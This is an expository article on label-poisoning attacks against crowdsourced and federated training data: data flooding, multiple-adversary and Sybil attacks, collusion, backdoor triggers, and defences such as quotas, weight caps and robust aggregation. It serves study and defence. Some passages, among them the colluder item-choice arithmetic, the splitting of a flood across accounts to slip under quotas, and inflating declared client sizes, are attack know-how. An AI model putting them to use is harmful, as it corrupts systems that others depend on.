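# Data flooding and multiple-adversary attacks on crowdsourced labels, and how to measure a learner's robustness to them

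## How labels are collected from many people, and how they go wrong

Data flooding and multiple-adversaries attacks corrupt a machine-learning system by giving it false labels to learn from. In data flooding, one dishonest contributor submits far more labels than the honest contributors do. In a multiple-adversaries attack, several dishonest contributors take part, and none of them needs to submit many. Dawson and Polikar (2021) defined both attacks in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* for the common situation where a developer needs more labels than a small trusted team could produce and so collects them from an unvetted crowd.

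These systems use supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each of which pairs an item (a photograph, an email, a sentence) with a label meant to give the right answer, such as "cat" or "dog". A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that reproduces these labels and, ideally, also gives right answers for new items. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes a basic version in which the algorithm picks, from a set of candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so if enough of them are wrong in the same direction, the algorithm will pick a wrong rule.

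### Where the labels come from

In paid crowd work, a requester splits a large job into small tasks and posts them on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers complete them for a reward. According to Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) in *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing*, requesters want good results quickly and within a budget, while workers want to earn as much as they can. These aims can conflict. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) point out in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that paying per answer encourages workers to answer quickly at the expense of accuracy. Some workers even write bots that appear to solve the tasks but return worthless labels, a problem that Dekel and Shamir (2009) took seriously in *Good Learners for Evil Teachers*.

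Some projects collect labels from unpaid volunteers. Dekel and Shamir's examples are Galaxy Zoo, where members of the public classify images of galaxies, and Stardust@home, where they look for particles of interstellar dust.

The cheapest labels come from people's ordinary use of a product. A search engine logs which links each user clicks, and its developers can treat every click as a label that marks the page as a good result. Spam reports and star ratings can also serve as labels. The developers don't control who labels which item, however, and some users have a stake in the outcome. For example, search-engine optimizers may pose as many different users and click on the pages they want to rank higher. Security researchers call these fake users Sybil accounts.

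A *labeler* is any source of labels that the collector treats as one contributor: a worker, a volunteer, a user account or a program. The number of labelers can differ from the number of people, even when everyone is honest. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) had 22 people, nearly all of them students on hourly pay, judge how clearly Mount Fuji was visible in webcam pictures. The labeling tool recorded 23 accounts because one student had two logins. Together they produced 23,894 labels in about 55 hours of active work, or about one every eight seconds of work.

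### Several labels per item, or one

According to *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025), the most common way to ensure label quality is to collect redundant labels, meaning several labels for the same item from different labelers, and keep the majority answer. Suppose each labeler gets a yes-or-no question wrong with probability φ, independently of the others. The number of wrong answers among n labelers then follows a binomial distribution, and the vote fails when a majority are wrong. If φ = 0.2, the vote fails 10.4% of the time with three labelers and 5.8% of the time with five.

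The calculation assumes that labelers vote independently, which fails as soon as they coordinate, and that φ is below one half. Above one half, every extra pair of votes makes a wrong majority more likely. Even honest labelers can push φ above one half. Of the Mount Fuji pictures that the project's reference annotator had classed as "cloudy", the crowd called 59% "obscured" and only 21% "cloudy". Extra votes would only have strengthened the disagreement, though the crowd may have been right, since the reference was one person's judgment.

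Redundancy also takes more time and money. At the pace of the Mount Fuji campaign, Bible and colleagues estimate that labeling the remaining usable pictures once would take roughly 400 hours, so three labels per picture would take about 1,200. To reduce wasted spending, Liao and colleagues tested a policy that predicts which planned answers will be in the minority and cancels them in advance. In simulations on the logs of a professional labeling platform, it removed over 35% of the repeats and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels, though the majority labels were the standard for comparison and may themselves contain errors.

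The bigger drawback of collecting several labels per item is that fewer items get labeled. A budget of 1.2 million labels covers 1.2 million images once, or about 133,000 images nine times. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which studies how well a few votes on an item predict the votes of a whole panel, found that additional votes help less and less. On one dataset, the first additional vote cut the prediction error by 0.583 units and the next by 0.221. In its simulations, spreading a fixed budget across more items did better than concentrating it on fewer in all 15 settings, and significantly better in 14. But extra items also bring diminishing returns. A classifier trained on a quarter of the Mount Fuji training pool came within 2.8 percentage points of one trained on the full pool, so a collector in that position might reasonably use the next thousand labels for second opinions.

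Khetan and colleagues studied when it is better to spend a labeling budget on one label per item than on several. For a two-class task with equally reliable workers, their upper bound on the learner's error is lower with single labels if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. Because this threshold comes from comparing upper bounds, the real one may differ. In one of their simulations, single labels gave better results even though only about one worker in five knew the answers and the rest guessed at random.

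Their result depends on knowing who gave each label. The algorithm trains a model on all the labels, compares each worker's answers with the model's predictions, then retrains with more weight on the workers who tended to agree with the model. A standard method that relies only on disagreements between workers has none to use when every item has one label, so it estimates that every worker is perfect. With that method, on the same budget, up to five labels per item worked better than one.

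When each item has only one label, there is no other label to compare it with, and the main clue left is the record of who labeled what. In *pooled training*, the developer discards this record and trains on all the labels as one dataset. *Labeler-aware training* uses the record, but that is not enough by itself. The algorithm of Khetan and colleagues begins with a round of training on everybody's labels, and if most of those are false, the honest workers will be the ones who disagree with the model.

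### Three models of wrong labels

To study wrong labels, researchers use three descriptions of how they arise, each more general than the last. A single image of a handwritten 4 is enough to compare them. The image is x_i, its true digit is y_i (here 4), and the label somebody gave it is ŷ_i.

Under **class-conditional noise**, the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true digit. These chances are listed in a transition matrix T, where the entry in row 4 and column 9 is the probability that a 4 is labeled 9, and each row adds up to one. For example, row 4 might have 0.90 under 4, 0.07 under 9, and the remaining 0.03 spread over the other eight digits. In the simplest case, *symmetric* noise, every label has the same probability of being wrong and all wrong digits are equally likely, so a 4 is labeled 0 as often as 9. Experimenters like transition matrices because they can set the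 amount of noise exactly. However, the model gives a clearly written 4 the same chance of a wrong label as an illegible one.

With **instance-dependent noise**, the chance of each label depends on the image as well as on the true digit. The label for image x_i follows a distribution π_i = h(x_i), where the function h turns an image into ten probabilities, one per digit. For a neat 4, h might put 0.99 on 4, but for a 4 whose top strokes nearly touch, it might put 0.50 on 4 and 0.45 on 9. If h gives the same ten probabilities for every image of the same digit, it reduces to the transition matrix. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) associates class-dependent noise with crowdsourced pictures of similar-looking classes, and instance-dependent noise with tasks like medical diagnosis, where some cases are much harder than others.

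**Labeler-dependent noise.** The chances also depend on who is looking. Dawson and Polikar write the label that labeler j gives to image i as a draw from a distribution of that labeler's own:

ŷ_ij ~ Categorical(π_ij), with π_ij = h_j(x_i).

One labeler may read the ambiguous 4 correctly nearly every time while another almost always calls it a 9. If there is only one labeler, j can take only one value, h_1 is simply h, and the formula reduces to instance-dependent noise. (The Dawid–Skene model, long the standard in crowdsourcing research, gives each labeler a separate transition matrix but ignores differences between images of the same class.)

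Dawson and Polikar illustrate the model using neural networks as labelers. They trained seven good-faith networks on different small samples of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and showed them all the same image of a 4. Four networks labeled it 4, and the other three labeled it 9, 2 and 1. They argue that purely instance-dependent noise would have produced the same wrong digit every time, but a single h could spread its probability over 9, 2 and 1 and produce these answers. Better evidence for labeler-dependence would be one labeler who keeps making the same kind of mistake across many images, and finding one requires a record of who labeled what.

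Pooled training does away with the distinction altogether. Suppose the collector hands out images at random and labeler j supplies a fraction w_j of all the labels. A label in the merged dataset then follows the distribution

Σ_j w_j h_j(x_i),

which is again a single function of the image. The learner faces what looks like one labeler, an average of all the real ones weighted by how many labels each of them gave. Somebody who supplies half the labels makes up half of this imaginary person, however many other people took part.

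### Honest mistakes and false labels

A labeler's intent considerably affects what the errors look like, but none of the three models includes it. A *good-faith labeler* tries to give correct labels, and their mistakes are *natural error*. An *adversarial labeler* gives false labels on purpose. The *noise rate* is the fraction of all collected labels that are wrong, whether by mistake or on purpose.

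The rate of natural error varies widely with the question. Dawson and Polikar's simulated good-faith labelers got about 7.6% of their digits wrong. In the Mount Fuji project, the crowd's votes matched the reference annotator's exact visibility class only 49.1% of the time, although merging the four classes into "good" and "poor" raised agreement to 90.2%. When the reference annotator relabeled 232 pictures after about three months, they changed 54% of their exact labels. This inconsistency is a good reason to treat a label as a random draw, as the formula above does, rather than as a fixed opinion.

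The formula h_j(x_i) still leaves out factors that vary over time, such as fatigue. Liao and colleagues found that fatigue over the course of a shift predicted disagreement with the majority, as did ambiguous images and differences between workers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly treats labeling as a measurement that depends on the item, the annotator and the context, and attributes the popularity of simpler noise models to researchers' poor understanding of the real sources of error.

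An adversarial label can look the same as an honest mistake. Dawson and Polikar also showed their handwritten 4 to three adversarial networks, which answered 2, 9 and 1, the same digits that the mistaken good-faith networks had given. Adversaries differ from good-faith labelers in how often they are wrong. Many methods for noisy labels rely on the labels being informative on the whole. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion*, for instance, requires in the two-class case that the probabilities of mislabeling a positive item and of mislabeling a negative one add up to less than one. For a labeler who reverses every answer, they add up to two, and enough such labels break the condition for the whole dataset.

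Bots fit neither description neatly, since their owners want the payment and do not care whether the labels are right. Dekel and Shamir argue that such labels can do as much harm as deliberately malicious ones.

### What an attacker may want

*Data poisoning* usually means putting malicious data into a training set. Diochnos uses the term more narrowly, for an adversary who can make a limited number of changes and chooses which examples to change. Under noise, even malicious noise, the examples the adversary can change are selected at random. A dishonest worker on a platform that assigns tasks at random is therefore closer to malicious noise, because the worker chooses the labels but not which examples to label. A user who decides which messages to report as spam chooses both, and so is a poisoner even in Diochnos's narrower sense.

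Attackers also have different goals. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) separates *untargeted* poisoning, which lowers a model's overall accuracy, from *targeted* poisoning, which changes its predictions for particular inputs. An untargeted attacker wants a digit reader to make more mistakes on everything, while a targeted attacker might want it to read one person's 4s as 9s and otherwise work normally, so that nobody investigates. The optimizer who clicks on a client's pages is a targeted attacker. A *backdoor* is a special case of targeted poisoning. The attacker adds a small mark, such as a white square in the corner, to some training images of a 4 and labels them 9, and the trained model then misreads a 4 only when the square is present. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the property of the system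 that the attacker wants to violate. The OECD lists these properties as availability, integrity and privacy. Untargeted poisoning attacks availability, while targeted poisoning and backdoors attack integrity.

Planting a backdoor is harder for an attacker who labels the pictures but doesn't supply them, because they can't add the white square and must use marks that some pictures already contain. Lowering overall accuracy requires only wrong answers. Dawson and Polikar define and test data flooding and the multiple-adversaries attack as untargeted attacks of this kind, and measure the damage as accuracy lost on the whole test set.

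## Data flooding: one labeler who supplies most of the labels

Dawson and Polikar define data flooding by the "overwhelming quantity" of labels that the single adversary provides, but they don't say how many labels count as overwhelming. The size of a flood is easiest to express as the *label share*, the fraction of all collected labels that comes from adversarial labelers. If the adversary gives n_a labels and the good-faith labelers together give n_g, then

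label share = n_a / (n_a + n_g).

The *labeler share*, the fraction of labelers who are adversarial, can stay small no matter how large the flood gets. In the largest flood that Dawson and Polikar simulated on MNIST, nine good-faith labelers gave 1,000 labels each and one adversary gave 49,000. The labeler share was 10%, but the label share was 49,000/58,000, or about 84%. A collector who audited the workforce would find that nine in ten labelers were honest and might well be satisfied.

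The adversary needs n_g × s/(1 − s) labels to reach a label share of s. Against 9,000 honest labels, that means 1,000 for a share of 10%, 9,000 for 50% and 81,000 for 90%. A person working at the pace of the Mount Fuji labelers would need about 110 hours to give 49,000 labels, though a program could do it almost instantly. All 9,000 honest labels are still in the dataset after the flood, so a developer who knew which labels to ignore could train the same model as before the attack.

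### How volume becomes influence

Pooled training minimizes the average loss over all the labels, where the loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits a label. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, regroup this average by contributor. If contributor k supplies n_k of the n examples, and F_k(w) is the average loss on those examples of a model with parameters w, the overall loss is

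f(w) = Σ_k (n_k/n) F_k(w).

The regrouping is only arithmetic, so it holds even if nobody recorded who labeled what. In the flood above, the adversary's average loss gets a weight of 0.845 and each honest labeler's gets 0.017.

Data flooding can defeat the basic algorithm, which picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If all of the adversary's labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 49,000 of them, plus the honest labelers' mistakes. A rule that reproduces the adversary's answers disagrees with at most 9,000 labels. If the candidates include such a rule, the algorithm will rank it above the correct one.

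### Dekel and Shamir's limit on each teacher

Dekel and Shamir wanted to protect a learner from bad labelers when every example has only one label. They call all labelers teachers, and the only information their algorithm uses about the teachers is which examples each one labeled. In their model, a collector splits m examples at random among k teachers. Good teachers may make natural errors. Evil teachers can answer however they like and can collude, but they don't know which examples the good teachers have.

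The learner is a support vector machine (SVM), which here sorts examples into two classes, +1 and −1. Each example is a list of numbers x, and the SVM learns a list of weights w, one for each number. The score ⟨x, w⟩ is the sum of each number times its weight, and its sign is the predicted class. The *margin* is this score times the label y, so it is positive when the prediction agrees with the label. The *loss* on an example is the amount by which its margin falls below 1, or zero if the margin is at least 1. Training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty on large weights.

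Theorem 1 bounds the harm to an ordinary SVM that trains on everybody's labels. Let S_g be the good teachers' examples, S_e the evil teachers' examples, and w* the weights that the SVM would learn from S_g alone (with the penalty rescaled to match). On the good teachers' examples, the objective of the SVM trained on everything exceeds that of w* by at most

(|S_e| / |S_g|) (1 + R‖w*‖),

where |S_e| and |S_g| are the numbers of examples, ‖w*‖ is the length of w*, and R is an upper limit on the length of any x. The proof is short. No single example can cost w* more than 1 + R‖w*‖, so the evil labels add at most |S_e| times that amount to its total. The SVM trained on everything has the lowest total of all, so it can't trail w* on the good examples by more than this. Dividing by |S_g| turns the total into an average.

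The bound doesn't depend on the number of evil teachers. The ratio |S_e|/|S_g| is one third if a quarter of the labels come from evil teachers, and 5.4 in the 84% flood. An SVM with all its weights at zero has an objective of exactly 1, so a bound above 5 doesn't show that the SVM has learned anything.

To do better, Dekel and Shamir limit how much each teacher can contribute to the learned weights. These weights are a sum over the training examples, w = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i, in which the *dual variable* α_i ranges from 0 to 1/m. It is 0 for an example whose margin is above 1, and 1/m for an example whose margin is below 1. A good classifier disagrees with many of an evil teacher's labels, so that teacher's examples have unusually high dual variables. The new constraint applies to every teacher t, whose examples form the set S_t:

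(1/|S_t|) Σ_{i in S_t} α_i ≤ (1/m) Σ_i α_i + ε / (m√|S_t|).

The left side is the teacher's average dual variable. The right side is the average over everyone, plus slack that the developer sets through ε. Teachers with few examples get more slack, since their averages vary more by chance. In effect, the constraint lowers the margin the SVM requires on a suspicious teacher's examples and raises it on the rest.

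Theorem 2 gives the same bound for the new algorithm, multiplied by

#V(w*)/|S_g| + (εm/|S_g|) Σ_{t evil} √|S_t| / |S_e|.

Here #V(w*) counts the good teachers' examples on which w* has a margin of at most 1 + (1 + R‖w*‖)|S_e|/|S_g|. If the two classes are well separated, few examples have margins this small, and the multiplier can be well under 1. The theorem also requires that the constraint not restrict any good teacher too much, which Dekel and Shamir show is likely when the collector assigns examples at random. In their example, 1,000 examples go to 40 teachers, a quarter of them evil, and ε = 3. The chance that the constraint affects a particular good teacher is then at most 0.0022, so the probability that it affects none of the 30 good teachers is above 0.93.

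In the same illustration, the second part of the multiplier is 0.8, so Theorem 2 gives a better bound on the damage than Theorem 1 only if fewer than a fifth of the good examples fall below the threshold. But both theorems give upper bounds, and the algorithm did better in experiments. Dekel and Shamir divided Reuters news articles at random among 100 teachers and flipped every label from between 5 and 40 of them. On three of six classification problems, with the largest numbers of evil teachers, the flipped labels increased the algorithm's error by only a fifth as much as they increased an ordinary SVM's.

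A flood violates Dekel and Shamir's assumption that most of the data comes from good teachers. If |S_e| is at least as large as |S_g|, the threshold in Theorem 2 is at least 2 + R‖w*‖, but no margin can exceed R‖w*‖. Every good example therefore falls below the threshold, so the first part of the multiplier is 1 and the bound is weaker than the one for an ordinary SVM.

The constraint also limits a teacher's influence per example, but not how many examples the teacher supplies. A flooder whose dual variables have the same average as everyone else's satisfies it, and 49,000 such examples still make up 84% of the total. The constraint can backfire for the same reason as the reweighting of Khetan and colleagues. Once the SVM has learned the flooder's answers, the honest teachers have the high dual variables, so the constraint limits their influence.

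Dekel and Shamir also tested teachers who supplied very different numbers of labels, using a variant of the algorithm for which they have no theory. They treated each of 99 news topics as one teacher, so five evil teachers sometimes controlled a large part of the training set. At low to moderate noise, the variant's added error was often 40% of the ordinary SVM's or less. Its advantage disappeared once more than 35% of the labels were false, far below the level of an 84% flood.

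### Quotas, equal weights and down-sampling

A more direct defense is to limit volume. The collector can set a quota and refuse further labels from anyone who reaches it. They can also accept every label but train on only a random sample of each prolific labeler's work (down-sampling). A third option is to keep every label and divide its weight by the number of labels its author gave, so that all labelers count equally. With a quota of 1,000, the adversary's 49,000 labels shrink to 1,000, and the label share falls from 84% to 10%, the same as the labeler share. Down-sampling to 1,000 or weighting labelers equally lowers the label share just as much, but the quota also saves the collector from paying for the other 48,000 labels. These limits apply per account, so one person with many Sybil accounts can get around them.

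A prolific labeler may simply be a hard worker. If the person with 49,000 labels is honest, a quota of 1,000 discards 48,000 of the 58,000 labels, or 83% of the dataset. Equal weighting discards nothing, but its effective sample size is only about 11,100 labels, compared with 10,000 under the quota. The usual formula for effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each label.

Whether this loss matters depends on how much labelers differ from one another. Suppose the collector wants to estimate a single number, such as an average rating. Each labeler has a personal bias with variance τ², and each label adds independent variation with variance σ². If labeler k has a total weight of w_k, the variance of the estimate is

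τ² Σ_k w_k² + σ² Σ_k w_k²/n_k.

Pooling all 58,000 labels gives 0.716τ² + σ²/58,000, because one person's bias dominates. The quota gives 0.1τ² + σ²/10,000, so it is better whenever τ is more than about 1.2% of σ, even when everyone is honest. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly concludes that when a model learns preferences from a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many examples each rater provides, and only more raters can reduce it. The calculation leaves out the benefit a classifier gets from seeing more items, so the case for a quota is weaker when labelers mostly agree and the items vary a lot.

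Equal weighting counts a person with ten labels as much as a person with 1,000, so each of those ten labels carries a hundred times the weight. An adversary could exploit this by giving very few labels. A quota avoids this problem because a labeler with ten labels still contributes only ten.

Privacy researchers face much the same choice. Differential privacy guarantees that one person's presence in the data barely changes the result. Algorithms provide this guarantee by adding random noise, and they need more noise when each person may contribute more data. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) treats the limit on each person's contribution as a trade-off between bias and variance, because a tighter limit distorts the data more but requires less noise. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) offers methods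 for choosing the limit, with results within a factor of two of the best possible choice when the range of values is bounded.

### Client weighting in federated learning

In federated learning, the data stays on people's own devices, called clients. A server sends out the current model, each client trains it further on local data, and the server averages the results. The original scheme of McMahan and colleagues weights client k by n_k/n, its share of the training examples, just as in pooled training. But the server never sees the data, so it has to rely on the n_k that the client reports. An attacker can therefore produce a flood without making any extra labels, by reporting a large n_k.

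Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, tested this on MNIST, with 60,000 images spread over 100 clients. (A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything at all.) One attacker declared 10 million examples, which gave it more than 99% of the total weight. The model did worse than random guessing, even when the server used a weighted median instead of a mean. A weighted median is the value with half of the total weight on either side, so a client with more than half of the weight determines it alone.

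Their remedy is to cap every declared size at a limit U. The server assumes that at most a fraction α of clients are malicious, and picks the largest U for which the largest clients in that fraction hold at most a share α* of the total weight. For the ten labelers above, α = 10% and α* = 50% give a cap of 9,000. An honest prolific labeler would then keep 9,000 labels instead of 1,000. An adversary could still reach half of the weight, so a cautious collector might prefer a cap of 3,000, which limits any one labeler to 25%.

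In the experiments, combining this cap with a median or trimmed mean kept accuracy stable under attack and barely reduced it when all the clients were honest. Ignoring the sizes was also safe in most attacks, but it lowered accuracy without an attack, especially with the median.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that a client claiming an implausibly large amount of data is easy to notice. They tested a less obvious lie, in which attackers with 100 images each claimed to have 2,500, the same number as each honest client. With 8 attackers among 20 clients, the attackers held under 3% of the images but got 40% of the weight. Accuracy fell by 20%, compared with 2–5% for flipped labels or reversed updates under the same two defenses. The result is also evidence against equal weighting, which would have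 given the attackers the same 40% even if they hadn't lied. A collector of crowdsourced labels is in a better position than a federated server because the collector can count the labels.

A client whose weight is capped can still send a large update. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, limited both weight and update size. A user's weight is min(n_k/ŵ, 1), so it rises with the user's number of examples, n_k, until that number reaches ŵ. The algorithm shrinks any update longer than a fixed length, then adds noise. On data from 763,430 users, the resulting model predicted the next word as accurately as one without privacy protection, but training took roughly 60 times as much computation. The method was designed for privacy, but it also limits a flooder because it limits the effect of all of one person's data. It is a weak defense,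 though, because at the privacy level they report, one user's data can still make an outcome about a hundred times more likely.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) learns the weights together with the model instead of fixing them in advance. It caps each client's weight and limits how many clients can have nonzero weight. With ten clients and one suspected attacker, the strictest setting excludes one client and gives the other nine a weight of 1/9 each, so a client gains nothing by claiming more data.

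### When a plain average is more robust

Servers often replace the mean of client updates with a *robust aggregator*, which drops or shrinks updates far from the rest. Under label poisoning, this can work worse than the mean. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who train on false labels but otherwise follow the protocol. False labels can distort an update only by a limited amount. A is the largest distance between a poisoned update and the honest average, ξ is the largest distance between an honest client's update and that average, and δ is the fraction of clients that are poisoned.

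With the plain mean, an error on the order of δ²A² remains however long training lasts. With a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, the remaining error is on the order of δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)². The trimmed mean has the better bound when honest clients have similar data, because ξ is then small, but the plain mean has the better bound when they differ so much that ξ is about as large as A. In that case, a method must be able to identify the poisoned clients to improve on the plain mean's order of magnitude.

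This is because honest clients can be outliers too. In one experiment, each of ten clients held the images of a single digit, and one client replaced every label b with 9 − b. A robust aggregator that drops the client with all the 7s leaves the model little chance to learn 7s. The plain mean was the most accurate method here. Unsurprisingly, it was still less accurate than a run without the attack, because the poisoned client held every example of its digit. When all clients had similar data, the mean did noticeably worse than the robust aggregators on the simplest model.

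These results assume that every client has the same number of examples, so they don't show that a mean can withstand a flood. We can model a flood in this theory by splitting the adversary's 49,000 labels among 49 clients with 1,000 each. This raises δ from 0.1 to 0.845, and the mean's error term grows about 71-fold. The robust aggregators have no guarantee once δ reaches one half.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to networks without a server, in which participants average their neighbors' models. The weighted mean's error depends on the poisoned fraction of the whole network, while the error of robust aggregators depends on the highest poisoned fraction among any honest participant's neighbors. In a fan-shaped network of ten participants, one of them poisoned, these fractions are 1/10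 and 1/3. On that network, the weighted mean was the most accurate when participants held different classes, but robust aggregators did better when participants held similar data. The weights come from the network's links, so here too participants can't gain influence by declaring more data.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose the labeler with 49,000 labels is honest but careless and gets 30% of them wrong. Those 14,700 wrong labels outnumber all the labels from the other nine people combined. If those nine make mistakes 7.6% of the time, the overall noise rate is about 27%. The label share is zero because nobody is adversarial. If the same person had made the same mistakes on purpose, the label share would be 84%, even though the dataset and the trained model would be identical. The label share therefore depends on intent, which the collector usually can't observe. A quota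 of 1,000 labels per person would bring the noise rate down to about 10% whether or not the mistakes were deliberate.

An adversary can also flood one rare class without supplying a large share of all labels. Suppose nine honest labelers sort 1,000 messages each, and 90 of those 9,000 messages are phishing. An adversary then finds 900 other phishing messages and marks them all as harmless. The adversary has supplied only 9% of all labels, and a quota of 1,000 labels per person has no effect, but 91% of the labels on phishing messages are the adversary's. If phishing makes up 1% of the test messages, a filter that misses all of it loses only one percentage point of accuracy.

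This is probably not data flooding by Dawson and Polikar's definition, since 900 labels are not overwhelming next to 9,000, but it has a similar effect on anyone who relies on the filter to catch phishing. Random assignment makes the attack much harder, because an adversary who couldn't choose messages would have to label about 90,000 of them to come across 900 phishing attempts. A separate quota for each class is harder to enforce, because the 900 messages are recorded as harmless and the collector would have to group messages by content instead of by label.

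Dawson and Polikar cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a victim of "malicious data flooding attacks from multiple adversaries", which combines two attacks they define separately. Under their definitions, an attack by many users acting together counts as a multiple-adversaries attack, even if their combined labels far outnumber the honest ones.

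## Multiple adversaries: many labelers who each supply a few

The labeler share is the natural measure of a multiple-adversaries attack, in which there are several adversarial labelers and none of them needs to supply many labels. If A of the J labelers are adversarial, it is

q = A/J.

If everyone gives the same number of labels, the adversaries' share of the labels is also q. In Dawson and Polikar's MNIST simulation, ten labelers gave 5,800 labels each, for a total of 58,000, and between zero and nine of them were adversarial. Each additional adversary replaced an honest labeler, so the number of honest labels fell as the attack grew, whereas a flood leaves all the honest labels in the dataset.

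Real attackers can rarely remove honest labelers, so they have to add adversaries. The arithmetic is the same as for a flood, with people in place of labels. Against 1,000 honest labelers, an attacker needs about 111 adversaries to make up 10% of all labelers, 429 to make up 30%, and 1,000 to make up 50%.

### Little evidence about each labeler

Suppose 300 of 1,000 labelers are adversarial and everyone gives ten labels. Neither a quota nor equal weighting reduces the adversaries' 30% share of the labels, because all the labelers already contribute equally.

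Ten labels are also too few to judge a labeler reliably. Suppose all ten are check questions, whose answers the collector already knows. Honest labelers get 10% wrong, and adversaries, who lie only some of the time, get 30% wrong. If the collector bans everyone with three or more errors, it bans 7% of the honest labelers and misses 38% of the adversaries. With 100 check questions and a ban at 20 or more errors, it would ban about 0.2% of the honest labelers and miss about 1% of the adversaries. But the longer test only works on labelers who give at least 100 labels, as flooders do.

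Comparing labelers with one another doesn't help much either. If two people each label ten items picked at random from 1,000, there is about a 90% chance they share no items.

### How many adversaries a majority vote can withstand

To see how well redundant labels protect against adversaries, suppose that five labelers, picked at random from a large pool, answer the same yes-or-no question. Honest labelers are right 90% of the time and adversaries are always wrong. A single label is then right with probability

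p = 0.9(1 − q),

because the labeler has to be honest and also avoid a mistake. The majority is right if at least three of the five labels are right, which has probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

| Labeler share q | One label is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 94.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 86.2% | over 99.9% |
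| 0.3 | 63% | 73.3% | over 99% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 57.5% | 79% |
| 4/9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 40.7% | 16% |

Without adversaries, taking a vote of five labels instead of using one cuts the error from 10% to under 1%. When adversaries make up 30% of labelers, the vote cuts the error only from 37% to 27% and still costs five times as much as a single label. When they make up 4/9 of labelers, the vote is no better than a coin toss, and above that share it is worse than a single label.

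If honest labelers are right with probability a, the vote becomes useless when the share of adversaries reaches q = 1 − 1/(2a). That share is one half if honest labelers never make mistakes, but only one sixth if they are right 60% of the time, so an attack needs far fewer people on a hard task than on an easy one.

The last column of the table illustrates the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that voters decide independently between two answers and that each is right with the same probability p. As the (odd) number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below one half. Every algorithm that Dawson and Polikar tested, including their own, failed under extreme numbers of adversaries, and they attribute this failure to the theorem. Adversaries who act alone lower p.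 If they collude, they can also violate the assumption that voters decide independently.

### Independent, colluding and competing adversaries

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so adversaries who always lie agree with one another even without coordinating. Colluding gains them nothing if the collector assigns the items at random, but it helps them a great deal if they can choose which items to label.

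Suppose 1,000 items have five labels each, and adversaries supply 10% of the 5,000 labels. If those 500 labels fall at random, fewer than 1% of items get three or more of them, and the majority is wrong on about 51 items. Colluders who can choose their items would put three labels on each of 166 items and decide the majority on all of them. With the honest labelers' mistakes on the rest, about 173 items end up wrong. Adversaries supply the same share of labels in both cases, but with collusion, one colluder's presence on an item makes it likely that two others are there too, which the theorem rules out.

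When a question has more than two possible answers, coordination helps adversaries even under random assignment. Suppose two honest labelers correctly read a digit as a 4, three adversaries each pick one of the nine wrong digits at random, and the most common answer wins. The 4 wins outright 69% of the time, ties 30% of the time, and loses only when all three adversaries pick the same digit, about 1% of the time. If the three agree on 9 beforehand, the 4 always loses. Colluders can also label everything honestly except the items they care about, which makes them harder for collusion-detection methods to catch.

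Adversaries can also interfere with one another. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) had several attackers plant backdoors in the same dataset without cooperating. Each attacker had its own trigger, a pattern of randomly colored pixels, and labeled the images containing it as a 2. The defender supplied 40% of the data, and the attackers split the rest equally. On MNIST, a lone attacker made the trained model classify 95% of its triggered images as a 2. With two attackers, the success rate fell to 51–55% each, and with five it fell to 5–13%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, followed the same pattern.

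Part of this drop may be due to dilution. The attackers' total share was fixed, so a lone attacker contributed 60% of the data, while each of five contributed only 12%. But dilution can't explain why two attackers who wanted different wrong digits did worse (27% and 33%) than two who both wanted a 2 (45% and 53%).

A defender also can't count on the attackers to hold one another back if one of them poisons the data more heavily than the rest. When one of the five attackers doubled its "poison rate", which controls both how many images it alters and how heavily, its success rate on MNIST rose to 98%, while the others stayed between 3% and 25%. When all five raised the rate to 0.9, none did better than about 3%.

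Rivalry offers even less protection against attackers who only want to lower a model's overall accuracy, because any wrong label helps all of them. It protects more when attackers' goals conflict, such as when two search-engine optimizers each want their own client's page ranked first.

### Sybil accounts and the price of an identity

One person can carry out a multiple-adversaries attack with Sybil accounts. Splitting the 49,000-label flood into 49 accounts of 1,000 labels each would satisfy the quota of 1,000. The label share stays at 84%, but the labeler share rises from 10% to 49/58, which is also 84%. This is still a flood in the sense that one person supplies all 49,000 labels, but the collector sees 49 labelers with ordinary workloads. Collusion among the accounts is also perfect, because the same person runs them all. Any system that gives each account one vote has this weakness,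 including the public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes.

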